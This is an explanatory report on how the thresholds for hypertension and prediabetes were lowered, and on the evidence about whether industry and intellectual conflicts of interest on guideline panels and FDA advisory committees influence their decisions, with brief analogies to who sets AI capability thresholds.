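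LeFevre also pointed out that the trials had selected people at high risk, and that over 90% of SPRINT's participants were already taking blood pressure drugs when they joined. SPRINT compared two treatment targets, so it provided little evidence on whether a healthy 45-year-old with a reading of 132 should start taking a drug or be told that they have a disease. LeFevre expected many such people to end up on drugs anyway. Intensive counselling lowers systolic pressure by only about 2 points on average, so many would still be above 130 at their next visit, and a doctor would find it easier to prescribe a drug than to leave a "disease" uncontrolled.

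The AAFP's last objection concerned conflicts of interest. According to *Disorders of Aging* (2018), the 2017 panel's 21 members had "no BP-related industry relationships", though they could still have had ties to companies over other products. The AAFP accepted that the panel had addressed relationships with industry, but complained that it had ignored intellectual conflicts. The panel's chair, Paul Whelton, had also chaired the steering committee of SPRINT, which was the main basis for the lower targets.

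Like Whelton, Jackson Wright and Jeff Williamson were SPRINT authors who sat on the 2017 panel. Wright had also served on the JNC 7 and 2014 panels, and was first author of the dissent and then of the SPRINT report. Someone with that history knows the evidence as well as anyone, but would find it hard to conclude that the trial mattered less than it seemed to. The equivalent in AI would be a researcher who designs an evaluation and then chairs the committee that decides which score counts as dangerous.

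It is hard to tell how much this affected the cutoff. Two other SPRINT authors, Suzanne Oparil and William Cushman, sat on the 2014 panel while the trial was running and signed the report that relaxed the target. Any panel meeting in 2017 would also have had to take SPRINT seriously. The panel with the most financial ties left the cutoff unchanged, while the panel that reported no ties related to blood pressure lowered it. Three panels are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the evidence changed between them, but they don't fit the simple explanation that panelists' ties to drug companies lead to a lower cutoff.

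The critics had commitments of their own. The AAFP had published a competing guideline with the American College of Physicians earlier in 2017 and had no part in developing the new one. LeFevre had helped write the 2014 report that the AAFP preferred, though he had not helped write the AAFP's decision. David O'Gurek, who chaired the commission that reviewed the guideline for the AAFP, told American Family Physician's *Policy and Health Issues in the News* (2018) that it had applied the same process and criteria to both documents. Outside family medicine, the European Society of Cardiology also declined to endorse the guideline, according to *The problem with blood pressure guidelines* (2018).

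The guideline's defenders, several of whom had written it, answered mainly with estimates of its benefits. Muntner and colleagues found that the people newly advised to take drugs were at higher cardiovascular risk than those JNC 7 would already have treated, so the extra prescriptions would go to people who could benefit. *Potential Cardiovascular Disease Events Prevented* (Bress, Colantonio and colleagues, 2019), which Whelton and Muntner co-wrote, estimated that meeting the 2017 targets would prevent more cardiovascular events than meeting either of the earlier sets. It also estimated that meeting the 2017 targets could cause nearly 3.3 million more serious adverse events over ten years than leaving blood pressure at its current levels. This partly supplied the assessment of harms that the AAFP had found missing, but it came over a year after the cutoff had changed.

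SPRINT's results in older people gave the defenders a stronger argument, because the 2014 panel had relaxed the target for that group. *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* recounts that intensive treatment reduced the main outcome by 34% and deaths by 33% among participants aged 75 or over. Intensive treatment also reduced mild cognitive impairment in the trial as a whole. SPRINT did not enrol nursing home residents, so it left out the frailest older people.

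### Where the line stands now

The United States and Europe now use different cutoffs. In its 2024 guideline, the European Society of Cardiology kept the definition of hypertension at 140/90 and created a category called "elevated blood pressure" for readings from 120/70 up to that cutoff. But it recommended a systolic target of 120 to 129 for most patients taking blood pressure drugs, if they can tolerate it. It also recommended drug treatment from 130/80 for people at high risk whose pressure stays that high despite lifestyle changes. Someone with a reading of 134/78 therefore has hypertension under the American definition but not the European one, and could be offered the same drug in either place.

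The ACC and AHA kept the 130/80 cutoff in their 2025 guideline but expanded treatment. Sayed, Peterson and Navar (2026), in *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines*, list a new risk calculator, a lower preferred target and broader treatment of lower-risk adults. They estimate that 33.6 million of the 180 million adults not on blood pressure drugs already qualified to start them under the 2017 rules. Under those rules, lower-risk people with stage 1 hypertension were to get only advice. They can now be offered drugs if three to six months of lifestyle changes don't bring their blood pressure below 130/80. This is close to what LeFevre had predicted. The 2017 guideline labeled more people hypertensive with assurances that few of them would need drugs, and the 2025 guideline made more of them eligible for drugs.

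Later trials have supported lower targets for people at raised risk. The Chinese STEP trial, published in 2021, compared a systolic target of 110 to 130 with one of 130 to 150 in 8,511 patients aged 60 to 80, and found 26% fewer cardiovascular events with the lower target. Two more Chinese trials, ESPRIT and BPROAD, reported in 2024. Both compared a target below 120 with one below 140, and they found 12% and 21% fewer cardiovascular events, respectively, with the lower target. BPROAD enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes, whom SPRINT had excluded. The 2017 panel's confidence in SPRINT looks more justified now than it did at the time, at least on how far to lower blood pressure in patients like these.

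They provide much less evidence about lower-risk people with readings in the 130s, who make up most of the people the new cutoff added. The HOPE-3 trial, published in 2016, came closer to testing this group. It gave blood pressure drugs or a placebo to people at intermediate risk, many of whom did not have hypertension even by the old definition. The drugs reduced cardiovascular events only in the third of participants whose systolic pressure had started above 143.5.

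## What happened when prediabetes was defined and then widened?

Prediabetes means blood sugar that is higher than normal but too low for a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The risk of diabetes rises steadily with blood sugar, so someone has to choose where the category starts. The American Diabetes Association (ADA), which represents both professionals and patients, lowered the starting point in 2003 and added another way to qualify in 2010. The World Health Organization (WHO) considered both changes and adopted neither.

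### The measurements

Doctors use three tests for prediabetes. A fasting glucose test measures the sugar in the blood after at least eight hours without food. In a glucose tolerance test, the patient drinks a solution containing 75 grams of glucose, and a laboratory measures their blood sugar two hours later. The third test measures HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells) with sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over two or three months and doesn't require fasting.

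Diabetes is diagnosed at a fasting glucose of 126 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a two-hour glucose of 200 mg/dL or an HbA1c of 6.5%. Expert panels chose these levels largely because retinal damage, a typical complication of diabetes, becomes more common around them. No comparable jump occurs at the start of prediabetes.

The oldest category below diabetes, impaired glucose tolerance, dates from 1979. It now covers two-hour glucose readings from 140 to 199. In 1997 an ADA committee added impaired fasting glucose, for fasting readings from 110 to 125, and WHO followed in 1999. The ADA coined the term "prediabetes" in 2001 to raise awareness, according to Fronteras Desk's *Investigative Report Calls Prediabetes A 'Dubious Diagnosis'* (2019).

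### From 110 to 100

An international committee convened by the ADA lowered the start of impaired fasting glucose from 110 to 100 mg/dL in the *Follow-up Report on the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (Genuth, Alberti and colleagues, 2003). It did this partly to make the category about as common as impaired glucose tolerance. The committee also looked for the fasting level that best predicted diabetes within five years in four populations. For each possible cutoff, it added the test's sensitivity (the share of future cases above the cutoff) to its specificity (the share of everyone else below it). The sum was highest just under 100 mg/dL.

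This method implies a judgement about the relative harm of missing future cases and treating people unnecessarily. At the cutoff where the sum peaks, a slight increase would miss the same share of future cases as it would spare of everyone else. If a fraction π of the population will develop diabetes, a person exactly at the cutoff has a risk of π/(π + (1 − π)) = π, the population average. The method therefore labels everyone whose risk is above average. If 10% of people will develop diabetes, Pauker and Kassirer's rule supports starting treatment at this cutoff only if the benefit of treating one future patient is nine times the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well.

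WHO and the International Diabetes Federation convened a group in November 2005. In WHO's *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006), the group kept the cutoff at 110 and objected that the ADA's method was merely statistical. It cited a study of middle-aged Americans in which lowering the cutoff from about 106 to 100 raised the share of future diabetes cases caught from 50% to 70%, but also raised the share of the population labelled prediabetic from 20% to 40%.

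The group also worried about the number of people affected. Lowering the cutoff raised the share of people with impaired fasting glucose from 9.5% to 28.5% in the United States, from 11.8% to 37.6% in Denmark and from 10.6% to 37.6% in India. NutraIngredients' *Diabetes risk revised upwards* (2003) had reported a forecast that prediabetes as a whole would become about 20% more common, which looks far too low given these figures.

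The ADA did have a practical reason for the change. Few doctors order glucose tolerance tests, and a lower fasting cutoff finds more of the people who would fail one. In Danish data, the lower cutoff raised the share of people with impaired glucose tolerance who also had a high fasting reading from 25% to 60%. But among everyone with a high fasting reading, the share who had impaired glucose tolerance fell from 25% to 20%. *Screening for diabetes with HbA1c* reports that Singapore had earlier decided against the lower cutoff because it would have labelled about a fifth of the population, only a fifth of whom had impaired glucose tolerance.

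### HbA1c from 5.7%

In 2009 an International Expert Committee appointed by the ADA and its European and international counterparts recommended using HbA1c to diagnose diabetes. It noted that people with levels from 6.0% up to 6.5% were at very high risk, but did not make this range a formal category.

*Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus* (American Diabetes Association, 2010) set the range at 5.7% to 6.4%. It acknowledged that any lower limit was "somewhat arbitrary" and said the choice should balance the cost of missing future cases against the cost of treating people who would never develop diabetes. It didn't quantify either cost. It argued mainly that a range starting at 6.0% missed many people who already had prediabetes by the glucose tests. Three of the supporting analyses were unpublished and credited to a personal communication.

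That argument built on the 2003 change, since the people whom a 6.0% limit "missed" included those with fasting readings of 100 to 109. However, the association could have set the HbA1c cutoff lower than 5.7%. By its own calculation, a fasting glucose of 100 corresponds to an HbA1c of 5.4%, so the 5.7% cutoff required higher blood sugar than the fasting cutoff it had already adopted.

WHO's *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011) accepted an HbA1c of 6.5% as the threshold for diagnosing diabetes but found too little evidence to make any recommendation about lower values.

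| Source of definition | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Two-hour glucose (mg/dL) | HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA, 1997 | 110–125 | 140–199 | Not used |
| ADA, 2003 | 100–125 | 140–199 | Not used |
| WHO, 2006 and 2011 | 110–125 | 140–199 | No range set |
| International Expert Committee, 2009 | Not revised | Not revised | 6.0–6.4% (high risk) |
| ADA, 2010 | 100–125 | 140–199 | 5.7–6.4% |

Under the ADA's definition, a person needs only one abnormal result to count as having prediabetes, and the tests often pick out different people, so each new test adds to the total. *The prediabetes conundrum* (Blond, Færch and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that about 38% of adults in the United States and about 50% in China have prediabetes. A Dutch study that used WHO's glucose criteria found 17% among people aged 45 to 75, although the populations differ as well as the definitions.

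### How many people develop diabetes

Most people with prediabetes do not develop diabetes within a few years. Blond and colleagues, drawing on research that includes a Cochrane review by Richter and others, put the share who do at 10% to 50% over five to ten years. They report that about 30% to 60% return to normal blood sugar within one to five years. The risk depends heavily on the definition:

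| Group | Reported progression to diabetes | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose first measured at 100–109, Oregon | 1.3% a year | 1.3% |
| Fasting glucose about 99–103, Mauritius | 15% in 5 years | 3% |
| Fasting glucose 110–125, Mauritius | 30% in 5 years | 7% |
| HbA1c 5.5–6.0%, several studies | 12–25% in 5 years | 2.5–6% |
| Impaired glucose tolerance, US studies | 6% a year | 6% |

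The Oregon figure comes from a study of 5,452 people summarised by NEJM Clinician, and the last row comes from NIDDK, the US government's diabetes research institute. WHO reported the Mauritius results, and the ADA reported the HbA1c results. WHO also cited a French study in which the gap in risk between people with lower and higher fasting readings was much wider than in Mauritius. Each year, about 0.6% of people with readings from 100 to 109 developed diabetes, compared with 4% to 5% of those with readings from 110 to 125.

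Some people whose blood sugar returns to normal were probably never far from normal. When researchers repeated the fasting test within six weeks, only 51% to 64% of people with impaired fasting glucose still had it, and most of the others tested normal. A patient who loses weight after the first test may credit the weight loss for a normal second result that would have happened anyway.

### What the Diabetes Prevention Program tested

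The main evidence for finding and treating people with prediabetes comes from the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial published in 2002. Its researchers randomly assigned 3,234 overweight adults to a lifestyle programme, the drug metformin or a placebo. In the lifestyle group, coaches helped participants aim for a 7% weight loss and 150 minutes of exercise a week. Over about three years, the programme reduced the rate of new diabetes by 58%, and metformin reduced it by 31%. Within three years, 29% of the placebo group developed diabetes, so the lifestyle programme prevented one case for every seven people treated.

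The gap in diabetes rates between the groups later narrowed, partly because the researchers offered lifestyle sessions to everyone after the main trial. After 15 years, 55% of the lifestyle group, 56% of the metformin group and 62% of the placebo group had diabetes. Damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves was about equally common in all three. But in a smaller trial in the Chinese city of Da Qing, people from the lifestyle groups had had fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths after 30 years.

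Both trials enrolled people with impaired glucose tolerance. The American trial generally also required a fasting glucose of at least 95. Many of its participants had readings below 110, but nobody qualified on a fasting reading alone. The ADA pointed out that participants' HbA1c averaged 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that treatment worked both above and below the average. If the values followed a bell curve, about a third of participants were below 5.7%. But they too qualified by failing a glucose tolerance test, so their results don't show what happens to someone whose only abnormal result is an HbA1c of 5.7%.

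Few trials have studied people with only a raised fasting glucose. In the DREAM trial, the drug rosiglitazone greatly reduced progression to diabetes among people who met WHO's fasting definition, but European regulators later suspended the drug because of heart risks. *A peer-support lifestyle intervention for preventing type 2 diabetes in India* reports a trial in Kerala in which the programme reduced new cases of diabetes by 34% among people with impaired glucose tolerance, but by only 5% among those with only a raised fasting glucose. The difference between these two reductions could have been due to chance.

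Even if the lifestyle programme reduced risk by the same proportion among the people added in 2003, it would prevent far fewer cases per person coached. At Oregon's rate of 1.3% a year, about 4% of them would develop diabetes in three years. Halving that risk, roughly the reduction the American programme achieved, would prevent one case for every 50 people coached, instead of one for every seven.

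### The critics and the association's reply

In *The epidemic of pre-diabetes*, the physicians Yudkin and Montori (2014) argued that the wider definition had made prediabetes two to three times as common, although no study had tested treatment in the added groups. It would cover about 493 million people in China. They warned of harm to self-image, insurance and employment, as well as the cost and side effects of drugs, and wanted governments to change the social causes of diabetes instead. They also questioned the use of metformin, because everyone treated takes the drug now to reduce by 31% their chance of developing a condition for which they might have to take it later. Early treatment could still be worthwhile if it prevented complications, but the American trial's 15-year results do not show that metformin did so.

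Marx (2024), an epidemiologist, described feeling confused and anxious after being diagnosed with prediabetes on the basis of slightly raised blood sugar, with no other risk factors. One patient's account can't show how common such distress is. For other people, the diagnosis may be the prompt they need to lose weight.

In a March 2019 investigation in *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller cited government data showing that fewer than 2% of people with prediabetes develop diabetes each year, according to Everyday Health's *Is Prediabetes a Useful Diagnosis*. He also reported that the ADA and experts who shape its guidance had received money from drug companies. Current and former chairs of the committee that updates the ADA's standards rejected the criticism, replying that the term "prediabetes" usefully conveys a person's future risk and that the prevention recommendations rest on the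 best current evidence.

That defence is stronger for some patients than for others. According to Blond and colleagues, the ADA especially recommends considering metformin for people with a fasting glucose of at least 110 or an HbA1c of at least 6.0%, for younger adults with severe obesity, and for women who have had diabetes in pregnancy. WHO and the 2009 committee used the same blood sugar levels. The American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists uses the ADA's wider ranges and goes further on treatment, advising doctors to consider weight-loss drugs for patients with a body mass index of 27 or more.

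The ADA kept its ranges in its 2025 standards. That year, *Contributions of 2-h post-load glucose, fasting blood glucose and glycosylated haemoglobin elevations* attributed two-thirds of prediabetes worldwide to raised fasting glucose and HbA1c, and called their causal link to complications uncertain. Blond and colleagues would keep the label but offer treatment based on each person's overall risk. WHO had suggested in 2006 that a risk score might replace the categories.

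### Did money move the cutoff?

The lack of trials in the added groups is a weakness of the definition no matter who paid its authors. Showing that money caused the change would require evidence about how the committees decided, and Piller's findings provide little. The federal database of drug-company payments to American doctors starts in 2013, ten years after the fasting cutoff moved and three years after the ADA added HbA1c.

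Companies had a motive to favor a wider definition. In 2003, American regulators had not approved any drug for prediabetes, and metformin was already cheap, but GlaxoSmithKline was helping to fund the DREAM trial of its drug rosiglitazone.

The committees' overlapping membership weakens a simple financial explanation. Five people who wrote the 2003 report (Alberti, Bennett, Shaw, Tuomilehto and Zimmet) also belonged to the WHO group that rejected its cutoff two years later, Zimmet as a corresponding member. Their personal ties are unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain both decisions. The groups also had different briefs. The ADA was advising American clinicians, while WHO had to consider the cost to health systems already struggling to treat diabetes. WHO also answers to governments, which save money when fewer people qualify for care.

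The choice of HbA1c range fits the suspicion somewhat better. Moynihan and colleagues found that the 2009 committee, which highlighted the range from 6.0%, had declared no relevant conflicts of interest. The ADA, which accepted industry money, then chose 5.7%. But the ADA also had its own reason to favour a broad definition, because an organisation that campaigns against diabetes can reach more people and raise more concern if more people are counted as at risk. That interest would remain even if the ADA stopped taking money from drug companies.

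## Do industry ties on guideline panels change where the line is drawn?

A handful of panels set the cutoffs for high blood pressure and prediabetes, and each change has several plausible explanations. Finding out whether industry ties influence panels in general requires comparing many decisions. A few researchers have done this for disease definitions, but the better comparisons are on a related question, whether experts with ties are more likely to favour a drug.

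### Sixteen changes to disease definitions

Moynihan and colleagues started with the diseases that cost American adults the most and the drugs the country spends the most on. They dropped conditions too broad to match to a single panel, such as cancer and back problems, which left 16. For 14 of these, they found a panel that had reconsidered the definition between 2000 and early 2013. Asthma and high cholesterol had two panels each, and one panel published separately on depression and bipolar disorder, so the sample had 15 panels and 16 publications.

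All six researchers then judged whether each proposal would increase the number of people with the condition. They agreed that ten would and that one would reduce it. The effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels created a "pre-disease", as with blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease. Others lowered a threshold, for instance by letting doctors diagnose depression in recently bereaved people. Still others adopted tests that find a disease earlier or in more people, such as more sensitive tests for heart attacks.

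None of the publications rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do. Six panels mentioned possible harms, mostly in a sentence or two. The heart attack panel, for example, noted that the new definition could affect patients' life insurance and careers.

Fourteen panels published disclosures. On average, 75% of their members had ties to drug or device companies, typically to seven each. People with ties chaired 12 of the panels. The companies with the most ties to a panel nearly always had a drug for that panel's condition on the market or in development. GlaxoSmithKline, which sold leading asthma drugs, had ties to 20 of the 24 members of one asthma panel.

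The sample doesn't show whether industry ties led panels to widen definitions, even though most panels widened them and most panel members had ties, because there were almost no panels without ties for comparison. Of the 14 panels with disclosures, 13 had at least some members with ties. The exception was the 2009 diabetes committee, whose proposal was one of the five with an unclear effect. The sample also had no comparison group of panels that left a definition alone, since every panel proposed some change.

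The share of members with ties also differed little between panels that widened definitions and the rest. It averaged 72% among the eight publications that widened a definition and gave full figures, and 73% among the six that narrowed one or had an unclear effect (the panel on depression and bipolar disorder counts in both groups). These samples are too small to rule out an effect, but they show no sign of one.

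The one panel that narrowed a definition dealt with anaemia in people with chronic kidney disease. Of its 17 members, 15 (88%) had industry ties, including 13 with ties to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition. The panel narrowed the definition to match the World Health Organization's, even though this would leave Amgen with fewer potential patients.

Even a larger sample would not separate the influence of industry money from that of specialists' own views. Companies want to hire leading specialists, and medical societies want them on their panels. Specialists may favour early diagnosis because they see the patients whose disease went unnoticed. If so, panels full of specialists would have many ties and widen definitions even if the money had no influence.

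### Are experts with ties more likely to recommend a drug?

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, gathered 21 studies that had a comparison group. They calculated a relative risk, which here is the share of documents favouring a drug or device when the authors had financial conflicts, divided by the share when they had none. A value of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

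| What the researchers compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 | 86 guidelines |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 | 629 reports |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 | 457 reviews |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 | 284 pieces |
| All four kinds of document | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 | 13 studies |
| Votes of individual committee members | 1.14 | 1.07–1.21 | 17,816 votes |

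The estimate for guidelines means that a doctor would find about one more favourable recommendation in nine guidelines by authors with ties than in nine by authors without. But the interval runs from a 7% reduction to a 69% increase. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites that interval in arguing that the extent to which conflicts influence recommendations "remains uncertain". Nejstgaard and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence of an association, because the estimates for all four kinds of document are above 1 and the combined estimate is clearly so.

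Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, though Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine the four kinds of document only after planning to analyze them separately. Confounding is a bigger worry, because in 15 of the 21 studies the documents with and without conflicts could have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs or patients. If companies spend most on experts in fields where new drugs work well, those experts will recommend more drugs for good reasons. The certainty of the evidence was low or very low under GRADE, a standard system for rating medical evidence.

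Two of the studies avoided part of this problem by each comparing a single pair of guidelines, one with conflicts and one without. One pair dealt with efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. In both pairs, only the guideline with conflicts favoured the treatment. This suggests that conflicts may influence recommendations, but two pairs are very few, and they may have been picked because the guidelines in each pair disagreed.

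### How the FDA's advisers vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether to approve a drug. Their votes are a better test of the effect of industry ties than guidelines are, because members with and without ties consider the same evidence on the same drug at the same meeting.

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues studied the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006). They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a conflict, but only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal.

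At 76 of these meetings, members voted yes or no on a specific drug. Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight. The result did not change at any of the 76. Many of the votes had been unanimous or lopsided, so removing a few members could not reverse them.

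The result was different in 2005, just after the study period, when the committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The case became well known because it was so striking, so it shows that conflicted votes can change a recommendation, but not how often they do. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) summarises a later paper, which argued that conflicts have little practical effect on committees' decisions.

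Lurie and colleagues also found that, in individual votes, members with any conflict were 10% more likely to favour the drug, but the link came from members with ties to a competitor of the company that made it. Those members were 20% more likely to vote yes, although a competitor would usually prefer a no. For ties to the maker itself, only 11 meetings were usable and the result was too imprecise to interpret. One explanation is that the FDA had already screened out the people with the largest stakes in the maker. Another is that people who work with any drug company tend to view new drugs favourably.

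*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Each result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a yes vote among members with ties divided by the odds among members without ties. The last column applies each ratio to a hypothetical case in which 60% of members without ties vote yes.

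| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Would vote yes, if 60% of untied members do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the company seeking approval | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for that company only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties bias votes and non-exclusive ties apparently don't. Only one of the results in the first two rows is statistically significant, but the p-values imply margins of error wide enough for the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 to be chance. The advisory board result is clearer, but its plausible range is roughly 1.6 to 15, and a company may invite people to its board because they already like its drug.

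Pham-Kanter's reassuring result for members with many ties may not apply to panels that set disease cutoffs. An expert with ties to several rival companies may have no reason to favour any one of them in a vote on a single drug. But every company that sells treatments for high blood pressure gains from a lower cutoff, so an expert with ties to a dozen of them has a reason to favour lowering it.

People who do not vote can also have industry ties. Lurie and colleagues counted 32 times that patient groups testified in public sessions while receiving money from a company the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has given less attention to the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than to the scientists.

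### Ties that nobody disclosed

Most of this research depends on what experts choose to declare. Since 2013, researchers have been able to check American doctors' declarations against the US government's Open Payments database. According to *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, the database records all payments and gifts worth more than $10 from companies to American doctors, and by June 2025 it held over 15 million entries. Most other countries leave such records to industry associations, many of which let doctors opt out.

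The newest check, *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines in Spain* (Martín-Benlloch, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2026), compared authors' declarations with the payment reports on drug companies' own websites. It covered 60 guidelines and counted each author once per guideline, for a total of 810 cases. Only 17% had a reliable declaration, while in 53% the declaration was inaccurate or missing despite earlier payments. Much of the 53% came from missing declarations, since some medical societies printed none. In about 10% of cases, an author declared no conflicts after receiving money.

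In the United States, the most recent work concerns psychiatry's diagnostic manual, the DSM, which defines mental disorders and so draws the kind of line at issue here. *Gender and geographic disparities among DSM-5-TR authors in relation to financial conflicts* (Diianni, Davis and Piper, 2025) found that 65 of the 116 American physicians who worked on the manual's 2022 revision received a total of $14.6 million from industry between 2016 and 2019. An earlier count, *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis, Diianni and colleagues), covered the panels and task force. BioSpace's *DSM-5 Panel Members Received $14.2M in Industry Funding* reports that meals were the most common benefit, going to 91% of the paid physicians, but made up less than 1% of the money. Davis and colleagues stressed that their study could not determine whether the ties affected any decision.

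Two studies compared declarations with the database. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) found payments to 81 (54%) of 149 physicians who had declared no financial interests when they wrote eye-care guidelines. *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors* (Mooghali, Glick and colleagues, 2023) covered 270 authors across 20 guidelines from different specialties. Of these authors, 37% disclosed ties, but 74% had received payments in the previous three years. Eighteen of the 22 panel chairs had received payments, and none of the 18 disclosed them accurately.

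In Mooghali's sample, about a quarter of the payments by value went undisclosed, a smaller share than that of authors with inaccurate disclosures. Over 80% of the total value was research funding that went through an institution. Some authors also counted as inaccurate because they had declared payments that the database did not contain. An older review, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, pooled ten studies and estimated that 32% of authors had undisclosed payments.

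Disclosure was much better at the American Diabetes Association. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* examined the association's 2021 standards and found that eight authors had industry ties in the year before publication, only one of whom had failed to report them. But the association asked only about that year, so an author could answer truthfully and still leave out a recent consultancy. Over three years, more than half of the authors had ties.

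Counting payments to individuals also misses industry funding of the organisations that run the panels. Katharine Elder, who studied Canadian guidelines on medications, said in Hospital News' *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in Canadian clinical guidelines on medications* that the researchers found no guideline whose organisation disclosed its own industry funding, although most such organisations routinely receive some.

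Undeclared ties can make the effect of industry money look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of authors with ties recommend a drug and 40% of authors without ties do, a relative risk of 1.5. If half of the authors counted as having no ties actually have undeclared ones, 50% of that group will recommend the drug, and the relative risk will appear to be only 1.2. Eleven of the 21 studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed relied solely on what authors had disclosed. But many undeclared ties are small, such as a free meal, and if these have no influence, misclassifying the authors who have them makes little difference.

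### Should panels treat intellectual conflicts the same way?

Some researchers think the focus on money overlooks a large part of the problem, which is intellectual conflicts of interest. Gordon Guyatt, a professor of medicine at McMaster University, called these conflicts "completely ubiquitous", according to the medical blog KevinMD (2012). He argues that scientists grow attached to their ideas and that universities reward citations, which gives panel members a reason to put their own research into a guideline. The family physicians who criticised the 2017 blood pressure panel made a similar complaint.

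Guideline developers have partly accepted the argument. The Guidelines International Network told its members to try to exclude people with "relevant indirect" conflicts as well as direct financial ones, according to I.M. Matters' *Principles issued for managing conflicts of interest during guideline development* (2015). Some Japanese panels apply the same rule to both kinds of conflict. The *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2017 edited by the Japan Esophageal Society* barred members from voting if they had written a paper on which the guideline relied or had ties to a company whose product was involved. The *Clinical Practice Guideline for Rehabilitation Nutrition 2026* also restricted voting because of academic interests.

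Others object to putting intellectual and financial conflicts in one category. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter in an older National Academies report on the FDA's committees, called intellectual bias "a different concern" from financial conflict. Nejstgaard and colleagues consider it problematic to label beliefs or schools of thought as conflicts, because no researcher is free of them. *Methodologists and context experts disagreed regarding managing conflicts of interest* (Akl, Karl and Guyatt, 2012) reported that experts in research methods and experts in the disease also differed over how to manage panel members' conflicts.

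There is almost no evidence on how much intellectual conflicts matter. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, which includes no difference. It is also unclear whether this conflict is intellectual or financial, since radiologists earn part of their living from screening.

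A biased judgement does the same damage whatever caused it, which is the argument for identical rules. But strong opinions and industry ties affect a panel differently. Opinions vary, so a panel can include people who disagree, as the 2014 blood pressure panel did. Industry money mostly favours more treatment, so adding more people with ties doesn't balance it. The Japanese voting rule is more workable than a ban on strong views, because anyone can check whether a member wrote a study under review. Akl, Munn and Khabsa have since asked whether panels should consider members' open-mindedness, which would be even harder to measure (*Management of Conflicts of Interest in Practice Guidelines*, 2026).

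### How large is the effect?

The estimates for guidelines, committee reports and individual votes suggest that experts with financial ties are about 10% to 25% more likely to favour a drug. An association of about that size probably exists, but it is much less certain that the ties cause it, because companies may choose experts who already agree with them.

A bias that small can still decide a close vote. Suppose nine members of an 11-person panel, the size of the 2003 blood pressure panel, have industry ties. Members without ties each have a 45% chance of supporting a change, and ties raise this by 14%, the figure for individual votes, to about 51%. If members vote independently, the ties raise the chance of a majority for the change from 37% to about 50%. If the evidence is strong enough to give each member an 80% chance of supporting the change, a majority is almost certain with or without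 the ties. This fits the FDA's record, in which removing conflicted members usually changed the margin but rarely the result. Panels that define diseases may be more affected by ties than these averages suggest, because choosing a cutoff is often a close call when risk rises steadily.

However, none of the comparative studies measured where a panel put a cutoff. It is plausible that industry ties associated with recommending a drug are also associated with widening the definition of a disease, since both benefit the same companies, but nobody has tested the second link with a proper comparison group.

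The people who set capability thresholds are company employees, often with shares, so they have stronger ties than most of the experts in this research. Under the FDA's rules at the time of Lurie's study, an adviser with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company could not take part. The medical estimates therefore come from a group that excluded the most conflicted experts, and they may understate the effect of conflicts when such people make the decision.

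## Which reforms of guideline panels have been tried, and did they work?

Medical societies and governments have tried several ways of limiting the influence of industry ties on guideline panels. Some rules require members to declare their ties, some bar members with ties from voting, and others keep them off the panel. Researchers do not seem to have randomly assigned panels to different rules, so the evidence on whether the reforms work comes from checks on compliance and, for gestational diabetes, from large trials that tested a panel's decision years later.

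### Disclosure

Disclosure lets readers discount advice from people with a stake in it, but for a long time many panels did not provide even that. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) cites a review of 431 specialty-society guidelines, which found that 67% of the guidelines gave no information about the people on the panel.

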